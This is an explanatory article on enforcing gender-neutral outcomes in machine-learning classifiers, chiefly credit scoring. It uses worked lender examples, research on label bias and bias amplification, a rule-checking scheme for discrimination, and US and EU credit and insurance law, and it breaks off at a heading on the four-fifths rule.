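# Gender-neutral outcomes as an explicit constraint on a machine-learning classifier

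## What a classifier learns and what it means to constrain it

A gender-neutrality constraint is a rule that an automated system's decisions, or their results, must not depend on gender, whatever patterns its data contain. These systems are mostly classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Machine learning builds a classifier from records of past cases, so nobody has to write the criteria by hand. If those records contain patterns that follow gender, the classifier's decisions will tend to follow gender too. The constraint is one remedy. It makes gender a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that decisions or outcomes must not depend on.

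### From past loans to a decision

A feature is a piece of information about a case that goes into the classifier. Lenders take features from credit reports, financial statements and transaction histories, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For applicants with no credit score, lenders can use rent and utility payments instead. A label is the known answer for a past case, such as 1 if a borrower repaid a loan and 0 if not. A lender could also use its loan officers' past decisions as labels, but the model would then learn to predict those decisions instead of repayment. Repayment labels exist only for loans that were made, since a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

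Training fits the model to these pairs of features and labels. The program makes a prediction for each past case and compares it with the label; Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the difference the loss. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total loss, and repeats. Suppose ten past borrowers look identical on every feature and seven of them repaid. The model has to give all ten the same prediction. If the loss is the squared difference, predicting either 0.5 or 0.9 gives a total loss of 2.5, while predicting 0.7 gives 2.1, the lowest possible. Minimising error therefore pushes the model towards the share of similar people who repaid. That number is the score, the model's estimated probability of the outcome. The procedure does not account for fairness, and a feature that tracks gender stays in use as long as it helps reduce the error.

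A classifier turns a score into a decision using a threshold, the value above which the answer is yes. Where to put the threshold depends on the consequences of mistakes. If a repaid loan brings a profit of *g* and a default costs *l*, a loan to someone with repayment probability *p* is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. That is positive when *p* exceeds *l* / (*g* + *l*), the break-even point that *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) derives for a decision maker under no fairness requirement. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt simulate a bank that earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider a case where a success brings 1 and a failure loses 0.5, which gives a threshold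 of one third.

A single threshold is the most profitable rule as long as a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of repayment for both men and women. It may not be if the same score corresponds to different chances of repayment for different groups. Wattenberg and colleagues simulate two groups that are equally likely to repay but have different distributions of credit scores. The profit-maximising bank in their simulation sets a higher threshold for one group than for the other.

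Two further quantities describe groups instead of individuals. The base rate, P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*), is the share of group *a* that has the outcome in question, here repayment (*Y* = 1). The selection rate, P(*D* = 1 | *A* = *a*), is the share that receives the favourable decision, here approval (*D* = 1). A lender can raise a group's selection rate by lowering the threshold, but this doesn't change the base rate of the group's applicants.

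### A lender with 1,000 applicants

A hypothetical lender has 500 male and 500 female applicants. Its model, which does not use gender as a feature, places each applicant in one of four bands of repayment probability. The lender gains 0.4 units on a repaid loan and loses 0.6 on a default. A loan with repayment probability *p* is therefore worth 0.4*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.6 units on average, so the lender breaks even at *p* = 0.6.

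| Repayment probability | Men | Women | Expected gain per loan | Decision at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 100 | +0.3 | approve |
| 0.7 | 150 | 150 | +0.1 | approve |
| 0.5 | 50 | 150 | −0.1 | refuse |
| 0.3 | 100 | 100 | −0.3 | refuse |

The men's base rate is (200 × 0.9 + 150 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.3) / 500, which is 340 out of 500, or 68%. The same sum for the women gives 300 out of 500, or 60%. The whole difference arises because there are 100 more men than women in the 0.9 band and 100 more women than men in the 0.5 band.

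Without a constraint, the lender approves only the top two bands, which contain 350 men (a selection rate of 70%) and 250 women (50%). The gap of 8 percentage points in base rates becomes a gap of 20 points in selection rates because the lender refuses the whole 0.5 band, which is mostly women, even though half the band would repay. On average, borrowers repay 480 of the 600 loans, 285 of them men and 195 women. The lender gains 300 × 0.3 from the top band and 300 × 0.1 from the next, for a total of 120 units. Of the 400 people it refuses, 160 would have repaid (55 men and 105 women), but the lender cannot tell them apart from the 240 who would not.

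The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and the direction of the difference is not typical. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited roughly 80,000 personal loans from a fully automated US lender whose model excludes gender, and found that men defaulted more often than women. Default rates among borrowers depend on the lender's approval threshold as well as on who applied, so they do not reveal the base rates of all applicants. Interviewees in *Mindsets and Management* (2025), which covers fintech lending, also observed that women were more likely to repay on time but less likely to get loans.

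The example also favors the lender by assuming a score that is accurate for both groups. The lender in the audit withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same features, again without gender. Their model overestimated the risk of lending to women.

### Goal, penalty or constraint

If somebody wants a smaller gap in selection rates than the current 20 points, the lender can include that aim in its calculation as a goal, a penalty or a constraint. The loans it makes depend on which of these it uses.

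If a small gap is the lender's goal, the lender also needs a condition that keeps it in business, because it could reach a gap of zero by refusing all 1,000 applicants. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) formulates a related problem, in which a bank maximises the improvement in a disadvantaged group's average credit score while keeping its profit within a fixed distance of the maximum. Profit is the constraint and the group's benefit is the goal. The formula has no term for the other group, so it guarantees nothing about how the two groups compare.

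As a penalty, the gap counts against the lender's gain at a fixed price. The lender maximises

gain − *c* × gap

for some coefficient *c* chosen beforehand. With the 1,000 applicants above, the cheapest way to narrow the gap by one percentage point is to approve five more women from the 0.5 band or to refuse five men from the 0.7 band, and either costs 0.5 units. If *c* is 0.4 units per point, the lender does best to change nothing and absorb a penalty of 8 units. If *c* is 0.6, it does best to close the gap completely. Someone who would be content with a gap of 5 points cannot get it by setting a price, because at any price other than exactly 0.5 the lender goes to one end or the other, and at exactly 0.5 every gap between 0 and 20 points is equally good. Real populations do not come in four neat bands, and the jump is usually less abrupt. Liu and colleagues show that in their lending model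 the penalised solutions run from the unconstrained policy, when the coefficient is zero, towards the strictly constrained one as the coefficient grows without limit.

As a constraint, the gap has a ceiling, and the lender looks for the most profitable decisions among those that respect it:

maximise gain, subject to gap ≤ *ε*.

If *ε* is 5 points, the lender can stop after approving 75 more women from the 0.5 band, which brings their selection rate to 65%. A policy with a gap of 6 points is not allowed, however much it would earn. In machine learning, a condition on group outcomes that the trained classifier must meet is called a fairness constraint. Methods of enforcing it range from altering the training data to adjusting thresholds after training.

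Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default whenever a requirement is meant to be non-negotiable. In one experiment, they trained a two-class classifier under the condition that the average predicted probability of one class be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then tried a method that keeps the 70% requirement as an explicit constraint and adjusts the weight on it during training. This method hit the target in 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that satisfied the condition. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked, so the experiment mostly shows how laborious the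 search is. They also construct a small mathematical problem and prove that no coefficient gives the right answer to it.

For a rule about gender, their point about accountability probably matters more. Anyone with the data can check whether a classifier meets the constraint "the gap is at most 5 points", but a coefficient of 0.4 doesn't specify how large the gap can be. A firm can lower the coefficient to regain some accuracy, call the change routine tuning, and report the accuracy without mentioning the resulting gap. To loosen a constraint, the firm has to change a number that everyone can see.

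Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties rather than constraints for soft preferences and for quantities with no sensible cut-off. Someone who wants to weigh equal approval against cheaper or more plentiful credit has a reason to make the trade-off explicit. Wilms and Heitz show roughly this trade-off by treating the lender's gain and the fairness of the result as two objectives, and mapping all the policies for which no alternative improves one without worsening the other. A classifier that meets the fairness condition on its training data may still miss it on next year's applicants, whether it was trained with a constraint or a penalty.

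A constraint must limit a specific quantity, and "gender-neutral outcomes" does not specify one. The gap in selection rates is only one candidate. The lender above never used gender as a feature and applied the same threshold to everyone. It also approved 70% of the men and 50% of the women, and among applicants who would have repaid, it rejected nearly twice as many women as men. If its board now requires gender-neutral outcomes, that rule alone does not determine what the lender has to change.

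## Norms that are stated and norms absorbed from training data

An explicit norm is a rule, stated in words or symbols, that a decision system must satisfy whatever the patterns in its training data. For example, the lender's board might order that the gap in approval rates between men and women stay below 5 points. An implicit norm is a standard that nobody stated but that a model picks up because its training labels or texts follow it. If the lender's loan officers used to turn down people who had taken a career break, a model trained on their decisions will tend to do the same, even if no policy document mentions career breaks.

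In *From rules to examples*, Campolo and Schwerzmann (2023) similarly distinguish two kinds of authority. Programming rules are explicit and prescriptive, while norms emerge implicitly from the examples used in machine learning. They add that the two coexist in practice, and a single lender can easily have both.

| | Explicit norm | Implicit norm |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A person or body one can name | Nobody in particular; it comes from many past decisions and from the choice of labels and features |
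| Can people read it? | Yes, in its text | No; they have to infer it from the model's behaviour |
| Violation | A result that conflicts with the text | None as such; a departure from past labels counts only as prediction error |
| Exceptions | Someone writes them in or has the authority to grant them | The model makes them for cases that resemble past exceptions |
| Change | Amend the text | Change the labels, the features or the training, then test what happened |
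| Unforeseen cases | The rule may not cover them, and a reader can see that | The model produces a score anyway |

The row on violations implies that if the model approves a woman with a career break whom an officer refused, training treats the approval as a mistake and adjusts the model to make it less likely, even if she would have repaid. The board's rule does not count the approval as a violation. The lender could also satisfy both norms by approving enough other women to bring the gap below 5 points while still refusing everybody with a career break.

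A rule that limits the gap in outcomes between men and women does not cover unforeseen cases, such as an applicant whose recorded gender is neither. Anyone who reads the rule will notice the omission, and the board can decide what to do. The model scores that applicant like any other, based on past applicants with similar features.

*NormGym* (2026) gives a reason to distrust a language model's own account of a norm it has absorbed. In the study, models inferred 50 norms from social interaction, and the researchers compared the models' final beliefs about each norm with the true one. The models often added rules that the norm did not contain, and some of the additions contradicted it. Stronger models tended to state more rules, and Claude Opus 5 frequently gave four or more for a single norm. The result applies only loosely to lending, because these models learned from interaction rather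 than labels.

### How a label carries a norm

The choice of label can matter more than anything else in the data. Fintech staff interviewed in Smith (2025), *The Gendered Algorithm*, said that some lenders give out small loans largely at random to learn who repays. Suppose the hypothetical lender once did this with 1,000 applicants with the same make-up as its current ones, while its loan officers noted whom they would have approved. Each past applicant then has two labels, "repaid" and "approved by an officer".

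Suppose also that the officers approved the top two bands, except for 70 people in the 0.7 band who had taken a career break. Sixty of these were women and ten were men, and they repaid as often as the rest of their band. The lender can train on either label, including career breaks as a feature and leaving out gender.

| Label used for training | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Expected gain |
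|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) | 20 points | 120 units |
| Approved by an officer | 340 (68%) | 190 (38%) | 30 points | 113 units |

On average, 49 of the 70 people refused in the second row would have repaid. Both rows have the same applicants and features. The "repaid" label records what a borrower did, whereas "approved" records what an officer thought right, but not the officer's reason. "Hired" is similar to "approved" because it means that an employer chose the person, not that the person could do the job.

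Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, tested how completely a model reproduces a preference in its labels, using 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then deliberately corrupted the labels by adding an average of *b* points to each man's score and subtracting the same from each woman's, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5. Their model received embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text, here from résumés, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation. It did not receive gender as a feature.

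When they admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score, the share of women fell steeply as *b* grew and was effectively zero at *b* = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because the model ranked weaker men above stronger women.

They also derived how much of the preference gets through. Take an application, rewrite it once so that it appears to come from a man and once from a woman, and compare the predicted scores. In their setup the average difference is

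baseline + 2*b* × *d*,

where the baseline is the difference a model would show if trained on the uncorrupted scores, and *d* is how much the rewriting changes the probability, judged from the embeddings, that the applicant is a man. If *d* were zero, the model could not pick up the preference from even the most biased labels. Isley and colleagues estimated it at 0.91. With *b* at 2.5, the labels favor men by 5 points and the model passes on about 4.5 of them. The baseline was −0.64, a slight tilt against men. The injected bias depended on gender and nothing else, which keeps the mathematics clean but is simpler than most real prejudice.

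Their remedy is partly an explicit norm. With the admissions staff, they listed 396 measures for reviewing applications, had a language model score every file on them, and trained the classifier on those scores alone. The difference between male and female versions of a file almost disappeared. Of all the methods they compared, this one admitted the most gender-balanced classes, with the highest true scores. It worked less well when they corrupted the labels in favor of economics, business and engineering graduates, most of whom are men. Although the staff had stated which measures count, the classifier still learned from the labels how much weight to give each one. Degree subject was one of the measures, so the quality of the admitted class declined as the advantage given to these graduates grew.

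The usual example is a recruiting tool that Amazon began building in 2014. As Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, the company trained its models on ten years of résumés it had received, mostly from men. By 2015 it had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges. It favored verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms, but this did not guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways, and it disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

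People disagree about what went wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the case as an example of data that accurately record an unjust world. Isley and colleagues point out that the same penalty could arise from fair labels if the models lacked job-relevant information that correlates with gender and used words like "women's" as a substitute for it. Dastin's sources also said the tool recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, almost at random, so it was probably a poor model in several ways. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to edit an absorbed norm than of where the norm came from.

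### When the model exaggerates the pattern

A model trained on past decisions may not behave like the people who made them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a working recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the CV database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI matching alone.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, documented this kind of exaggeration in image recognition. They used a collection of pictures in which people had marked the activity and who was doing it. For each activity they computed

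share of men = images with a man / (images with a man + images with a woman).

In the training images, 33% of the people cooking were men. When Zhao and colleagues' trained model labelled new images, it labelled only 16% of the cooks as men. They call this increase in skew bias amplification. It averaged 4.2 percentage points across 212 activities in their test images and 4.0 points across 66 kinds of object in a second collection. It tended to be larger for activities that were more skewed in the training data.

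The models in that study are nearly ten years old and its exact figures are out of date, but simple arithmetic shows one reason for the effect. Suppose a model can identify cooking in a picture but not the cook's gender. If 67% of the cooks in its training data were women, always guessing "woman" is right 67% of the time. Guessing men and women in the same proportions as the data is right only 0.67² + 0.33², or about 56%, of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favors the constant guess, which labels the male cooks in these pictures as women.

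More recent theory supports this view. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show that when a majority and a minority differ in size and variance, standard training can produce "stereotypical" predictors, which fit the majority and neglect features specific to the minority. They also derive a minimum amount of extra training needed to overcome this.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English language learners, defines amplification as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in the data, and traces it to the kinds of error the model makes for each group. For the lender, the repayment gap between men and women is 8 points and the approval gap is 20, so the amplification is 12. Among the men, the lender approves 65 who default and refuses 55 who would have repaid. It therefore approves 10 more men than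 would repay, which puts their selection rate 2 points above their base rate. Among the women, it approves 55 who default and refuses 105 who would have repaid, so their selection rate is 10 points below their base rate. This amplification occurs even though the scores and repayment labels are accurate and no loan officer is prejudiced.

Later measures also distinguish the direction of the effect, as *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) does for image captions. A model may use the person's gender to predict the activity, or the activity to predict the gender. For a lender, the concern is the first direction, gender's effect on the decision.

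### A stated rule that enforced an absorbed norm

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix amplification with an explicit constraint. For every activity, the share of men in the model's predictions had to satisfy

*b** − 0.05 ≤ share of men ≤ *b** + 0.05,

where *b** is a target share. No single image can meet or break such a condition, so they applied it to the whole set of predictions at once. Their algorithm labels all the images, counts men and women for each activity, and adjusts a weight on every condition that the result breaks. It then labels the images again with the new weights, for up to 100 rounds.

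Although the margin was formally a constraint, the method often failed to meet it on the test images. The number of activities outside the margin fell from 149 to 102, and the number of object types from 38 to 16. Average amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, while accuracy fell by about a tenth of a percentage point or less. In the cooking example, the share of men rose from 16% to 20%, well short of the 28% that the margin required.

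The target matters more here than the shortfall. The formula works with any *b**, and setting it to 0.5 would have required equal numbers of men and women in every activity. Zhao and colleagues set it to the share in the training data. This makes sense for labelling pictures, because if a third of the cooks in the pictures are men, a model that labels half of them as men mislabels many pictures. Lending decisions are different because there is no reason to treat the old ratio as correct.

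If the lender copied the method, it might require women's share of all approvals to stay within 5 points of what it was under the loan officers. Of the 530 people the officers approved, 190 (36%) were women, so the permitted range would be roughly 31% to 41%. The model trained on repayment approves 600 people, of whom 250 (almost 42%) are women, which breaks the rule. To comply, the lender would have to refuse some of these women or approve more men. Its rule would be written down, precise and easy to audit, but it would enforce the officers' unwritten view of career breaks.

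### The objection that data only describe

One of the fintech founders Smith interviewed said that "data is the truth" and "will never lie", and that his company therefore collects no information on gender, religion or race. A respectable argument supports this attitude. Since a dataset records what happened and a norm concerns what ought to happen, it seems mistaken to look for norms in one.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, would accept much of that. They rely on the is–ought gap, the principle that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a conclusion about what one should do. For example, the fact that people behave in racist ways does not imply that they ought to. But this principle counts against the founder's position. A company that lends to whomever its model scores highly has already gone from "is" to "ought", and that step needs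 an extra premise, such as "we should lend to the people we used to lend to". Kim and colleagues consider a similar premise, that machines ought to have our values no matter what. They grant that it would bridge the gap, then ask what could justify it.

The objection is right that past approvals cannot justify future ones. But past approvals can still contain norms in the sense that matters here, which is a standard that people's judgments followed and that the model will follow too. The company supplies the missing premise by using the model, usually without anybody writing that premise down.

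The objection has more force for a label like "repaid", especially if the lender handed out the loans at random. Even then, someone chose to predict repayment. Two large fintechs told Smith that a key part of their credit assessment is a customer's lifetime value, which is the revenue they expect from interest, fees and long-term use, minus costs. Interviewees associated bigger loans and late payments, which bring in fees, more often with men. Smith suggests that predicting lifetime value may therefore tilt lending towards men even where women repay more reliably. Smith inferred this from interviews, since none of the companies provided raw lending data, but it shows how the choice of a factual label can favor one gender. Smith calls the broader pattern "encoded gender norms".

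A classifier trained on one label has no separate output for what should happen. Language models can be asked both "who is likely to be picked" and "who should be picked", and Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, found that models differ widely in whether they treat the two questions differently. Models also seem better at descriptive questions. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), they predicted how people would react to someone's behaviour more accurately than how people believe one should react.

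### Asking only for facts

One way to keep people's judgments out of labels is to ask them only for facts, then apply a written rule to those facts. A platform might have workers mark which comments contain obscene language, train a model on those labels, and program it to treat every obscene comment as a violation. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reproduces the judgments people make when they apply the rule themselves, using four fictional codes modelled on real ones.

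| Code | An item breaks the code if any of these is true |
|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | It shows a lot of skin; it has text, graphics or images on it; it includes short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; appears aggressive |
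| Comments in an online forum | Negative about race, gender, religion or another sensitive characteristic; threatening; obscene |

For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts. Twenty online workers labelled each item in a factual condition, and 20 others labelled it in a normative condition. In the factual condition, workers saw no rule and answered only whether each of the three features was present. The researchers then applied the code mechanically, counting a violation if a worker had ticked any feature. In the normative condition, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

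The two procedures gave different results, although logically they should agree. The share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation differed, ignoring direction, by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and about 20 for meals and dogs. Overall, the factual condition produced more violations under all four codes, by less than 8 points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, workers were less likely to see the feature when judging a violation.

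The disagreement was greatest on hard cases. Judgments differed significantly between the two conditions for 38% of all meals, and for 63% of meals whose factual labels were divided. Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether this was because workers in the normative condition knew more about the situation. They gave a third group the context for the facts, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, and its answers still differed from the normative ones.

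They then trained models on each set of labels and tested them against human judgments of violation. Under all four codes, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more likely to flag a violation where people had found none. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On the forum comments, switching a small language model from factual to normative labels raised its accuracy by 5.54%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model raised it by only 2.12%. Both models are out of date, and the comparison would look different with current ones. But the mismatch is in the labels, so a more capable model trained on the factual set would presumably reproduce the harsher standard more accurately.

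The workers were all from an online labor platform in the US and Canada, and the researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the size of the gap may differ in ordinary cases. They hypothesize that people give the benefit of the doubt when a judgment could harm someone, but the experiments do not test this directly.

### The objection that stated rules need judgment too

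None of the four codes mentions the benefit of the doubt, yet people who applied them apparently gave it. This suggests an objection from the opposite side, that explicit norms may not be so different from implicit ones if even a dress code depends on unwritten standards about how short a short skirt is. Lawyers have long known this problem. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way a general word has clear applications and some doubtful ones. Diver, Duarte and colleagues cite Hart in *Research Study on Text-Driven Law* and hold that this uncertainty calls for stabilising the meaning of legal language, though not for freezing it.

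Applying a rule requires facts as well as interpretation. Kim and colleagues note that applying "Thou shalt not kill" to an action requires knowing the facts about that action. They propose that principles supply the "ought" and machine learning supplies only the factual information the principles call for. Balagopalan and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether the "ought" and the facts can be separated so neatly when the facts are a matter of opinion, such as whether a dog looks aggressive. The proposal is more plausible for facts such as whether a loan was repaid.

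The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the rule. "Treat men and women fairly" leaves nearly everything to judgment. "The gap in approval rates must be at most 5 points" leaves much less, although someone still has to decide whether to count people who withdraw their applications, over what period to measure the gap, and how to record gender. The board can write those decisions down next to the rule, where an applicant or a regulator can dispute them. Nobody could dispute the officers' view of career breaks until a comparison of their decisions with the repayment records revealed it.

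## Rules that decision systems have had to obey

If the lender's board limits the gap in approval rates, it imposes an explicit norm on its own firm. Legislators, courts and regulators have imposed such norms on lenders, insurers, employers and an advertising platform. Some of these rules restrict the inputs to a decision, and others restrict the outcomes. They also differ in how much deviation and which exceptions they allow, and in who checks compliance.

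### Forbidden and permitted

Deontic logic deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (Criado, Ferrer and Such, 2020) uses two of its operators to state rules for machine-learning systems: F ("it is forbidden that") and P ("it is permitted that"). Each kind of prohibition has a matching kind of permission, which makes an exception to it.

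| | Prohibition, applied to gender | Example of a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Input rule | F(gender is an input) | A school may consider religion when hiring a teacher of religion |
| Proxy rule | F(gender is a function of the inputs) | A fire service may use fitness tests, although strength correlates with gender |
| Outcome rule | F(one gender's rate for an outcome is too far below the highest rate) | Women who drive for Uber may earn less on average if experience and the time and place of rides explain the gap |

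A proxy is an input other than gender that carries information about gender. Criado and colleagues give the example of a company that stops hiring women with young children, then switches to rejecting anyone who has recently taken a career break. The new policy doesn't mention women, but it excludes many of the same people.

The outcome rule needs a number. It forbids any case in which

Pr(*O* = *o* | gender = *g*) < *x* × max Pr(*O* = *o* | gender = *g*′),

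where *o* is an outcome, *g* is a gender, the maximum is over all genders *g*′, and *x* lies between 0 and 1. If *x* is 0.8, every gender must receive each outcome at a rate of at least 80% of the highest.

The hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants approves 70% of the men and 50% of the women. Its impact ratio, the lower selection rate divided by the higher, is 50/70 or 0.71, so it breaks the rule. Criado and colleagues also apply the rule to unfavorable outcomes. The lender fails here too, because it refuses 30% of the men and 50% of the women, a ratio of 0.6. A lender that approved 90% of men and 80% of women would pass on approvals, with a ratio of 0.89, but fail on refusals, with a ratio of 0.5.

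Lawyers classify discrimination slightly differently. Direct discrimination, or disparate treatment in US law, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means using a neutral practice that harms one group more. Criado and colleagues classify violations of both the input rule and the proxy rule as direct discrimination. In *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a 2021 report for the European Commission, Gerards and Xenidis argue that algorithms blur the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination. The distinction matters in EU law because a firm has far fewer ways to justify direct discrimination.

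Permission to use gender as an input also covers its proxies, but does not by itself allow unequal outcomes. An employer could therefore be allowed to consider gender to recruit more women, as long as neither gender ends up at a disproportionate disadvantage.

### A program that checks the rules

To check a system, a user supplies a record of its decisions, its inputs, the protected attributes, any permissions and a value for *x*. The program of Criado and colleagues then works as follows:

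1. It writes out every prohibition. With two genders and two possible decisions, gender alone produces six: one about inputs, one about proxies and four about outcomes.
2. If a protected attribute is among the inputs without permission, it records a provisional violation. It then drops the proxy rule for that attribute, which would be redundant.
3. For each attribute that is neither an input nor permitted as one, it looks for the smallest sets of inputs that determine the attribute. It records a provisional violation unless a permission covers the link.
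4. It compares outcome rates across groups. A ratio below *x* is a violation unless someone has permitted it, and it also confirms any provisional violation for the same attribute.

If the outcomes are within the tolerance, Criado and colleagues keep the provisional violations in the report as "inconsequential", because such violations may indicate bad practice. A university that considers applicants' disability status may be acting wrongly even if this hardly changes whom it admits.

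The report also lists the permissions and the value of *x*, so readers can see which assumptions a clean result depends on. This is useful because whoever writes the permissions can greatly affect the result. In a small credit example, Criado and colleagues permit salary to reveal gender because the lender uses it to judge whether people can repay. The program would then never report salary as a proxy, although the outcome rule would still apply to the lender's decisions.

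For proxies, they used normalised mutual information to measure how closely each input is related to a protected attribute. The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they correspond perfectly. They set the threshold at 0.6, which is high. In the earlier example, where 60 women and 10 men among the lender's 1,000 applicants have taken a career break, the measure is only about 0.05, because the feature gives little information about the gender of the other 930 applicants. The program would miss a career-break policy like the one that Criado and colleagues use to explain the proxy rule. The outcome rule might catch it, but only if the policy lowered women's approval rate enough.

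Criado and colleagues set *x* at 0.8 for outcomes, following the US four-fifths rule, and counted only statistically significant differences. They tested the program on two public datasets. One of them, Adult, covers 48,842 people and records whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. They permitted unequal outcomes by age because age is related to experience and seniority. Among other violations, the program found that women, Black people and people from Nicaragua were too rarely in the higher income class. It also counted as a violation that married people were too rarely in the lower class, although that outcome favors them.

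The German credit dataset labels 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks. With a similar permission for age, the program reported one violation, that foreign workers were too rarely good risks. It reported none for gender, but the dataset combines sex with personal status in a single attribute, so the program did not simply compare men with women.

Both tests used the outcomes recorded in the data in place of a classifier's decisions. The Adult result therefore describes an income gap that a classifier might learn, not one that a classifier produced. Criado and colleagues designed the scheme for people without technical training but left studies with such users for later.

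### Credit and insurance rules about inputs

Real rules have the same parts, though their authors seldom set them out so neatly.

| Rule | What it forbids | Tolerance | Main exceptions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Considering an applicant's sex | None | Certain programs for groups with special social needs | Regulators and courts |
| EU insurance law since December 2012 | Individual premiums or benefits that differ because of sex | None | Genuine risk factors that correlate with sex | National authorities and courts |
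| US four-fifths rule for employment | A selection rate too far below the highest group's | Down to 80% of the highest rate | Practices the employer can justify; very small numbers | Federal agencies and courts |
| Meta's settlement on housing ads | Showing an ad to men and women in proportions too far from a baseline | 5 or 10 percentage points, for a set share of ads | Ads with fewer than 300 views | An outside reviewer, the Justice Department and a court |

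The US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. Lenders at the time could require a woman to reapply for credit when she married, usually in her husband's name, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*. The Act covers banks, shops, card companies and credit unions. Regulation B, which implements it, bars lenders from considering sex when they evaluate an applicant. But it allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, provided that the system doesn't count old age against the applicant.

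The hypothetical lender complies with this rule despite the 20-point gap in its approval rates. Regulation B also generally forbids lenders to ask for an applicant's sex. Exceptions include home loans, for which lenders must ask so that regulators can monitor them. For most other loans, a lender that follows this ban lacks the data to check whether its approval rates differ by sex.

European insurers long had a kind of exception that US lenders lack. Article 5 of the EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment in goods and services forbade differences in individuals' premiums and benefits because of sex. Its second paragraph let member states permit proportionate differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this option for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law.

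In March 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the second paragraph, which allowed an exception, with effect from December 21, 2012, and left the prohibition in place. The court objected that the exception could continue indefinitely even though the directive aimed at equal treatment. It did not dispute that men and women present different risks on average.

The European Commission then issued guidelines on the scope of the prohibition. An insurer may not quote different prices to a man and a woman who are otherwise alike. It may still collect data on sex, for example to estimate its total liabilities. It may also charge more to insure cars with powerful engines, even if men drive more of them, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. The guidelines therefore strictly bar sex as an input to individual prices but broadly permit proxies for it, and they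 don't require men and women to pay the same on average.

Insurers had a reason to use that permission more after the ban. The economist Stephen McDonald compared British car-insurance quotes for different occupations before and after December 2012. For young drivers, among whom men and women differ most in risk, quotes rose in mostly male occupations relative to mostly female ones. This suggests that insurers used people's jobs to recover some of the lost information. Removing one variable from a pricing model tends to increase the weight on whatever correlates with it, so the result does not show that any insurer intended to discriminate.

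A Finnish case from 2018 concerned a lender, Svea Ekonomi, that openly used sex in its credit scoring. The company had refused a man in his thirties credit for an online purchase. Its scoring system awarded points for age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how often people in each category defaulted. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The company had not checked the man's own income or finances, and he had no record of payment defaults.

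Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal found that a man who was refused credit would have received it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It prohibited the company from continuing the practice and set a fine of €100,000 if the company disobeyed. It was enough that sex had counted against one man, without proof that men as a group received too little credit. The company's statistics may well have been accurate, but that was no defence. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, who could demand an explanation of the scores, brought the case to the tribunal. An applicant who sees only a refusal has little chance of discovering how sex affected it.

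### The four-fifths rule

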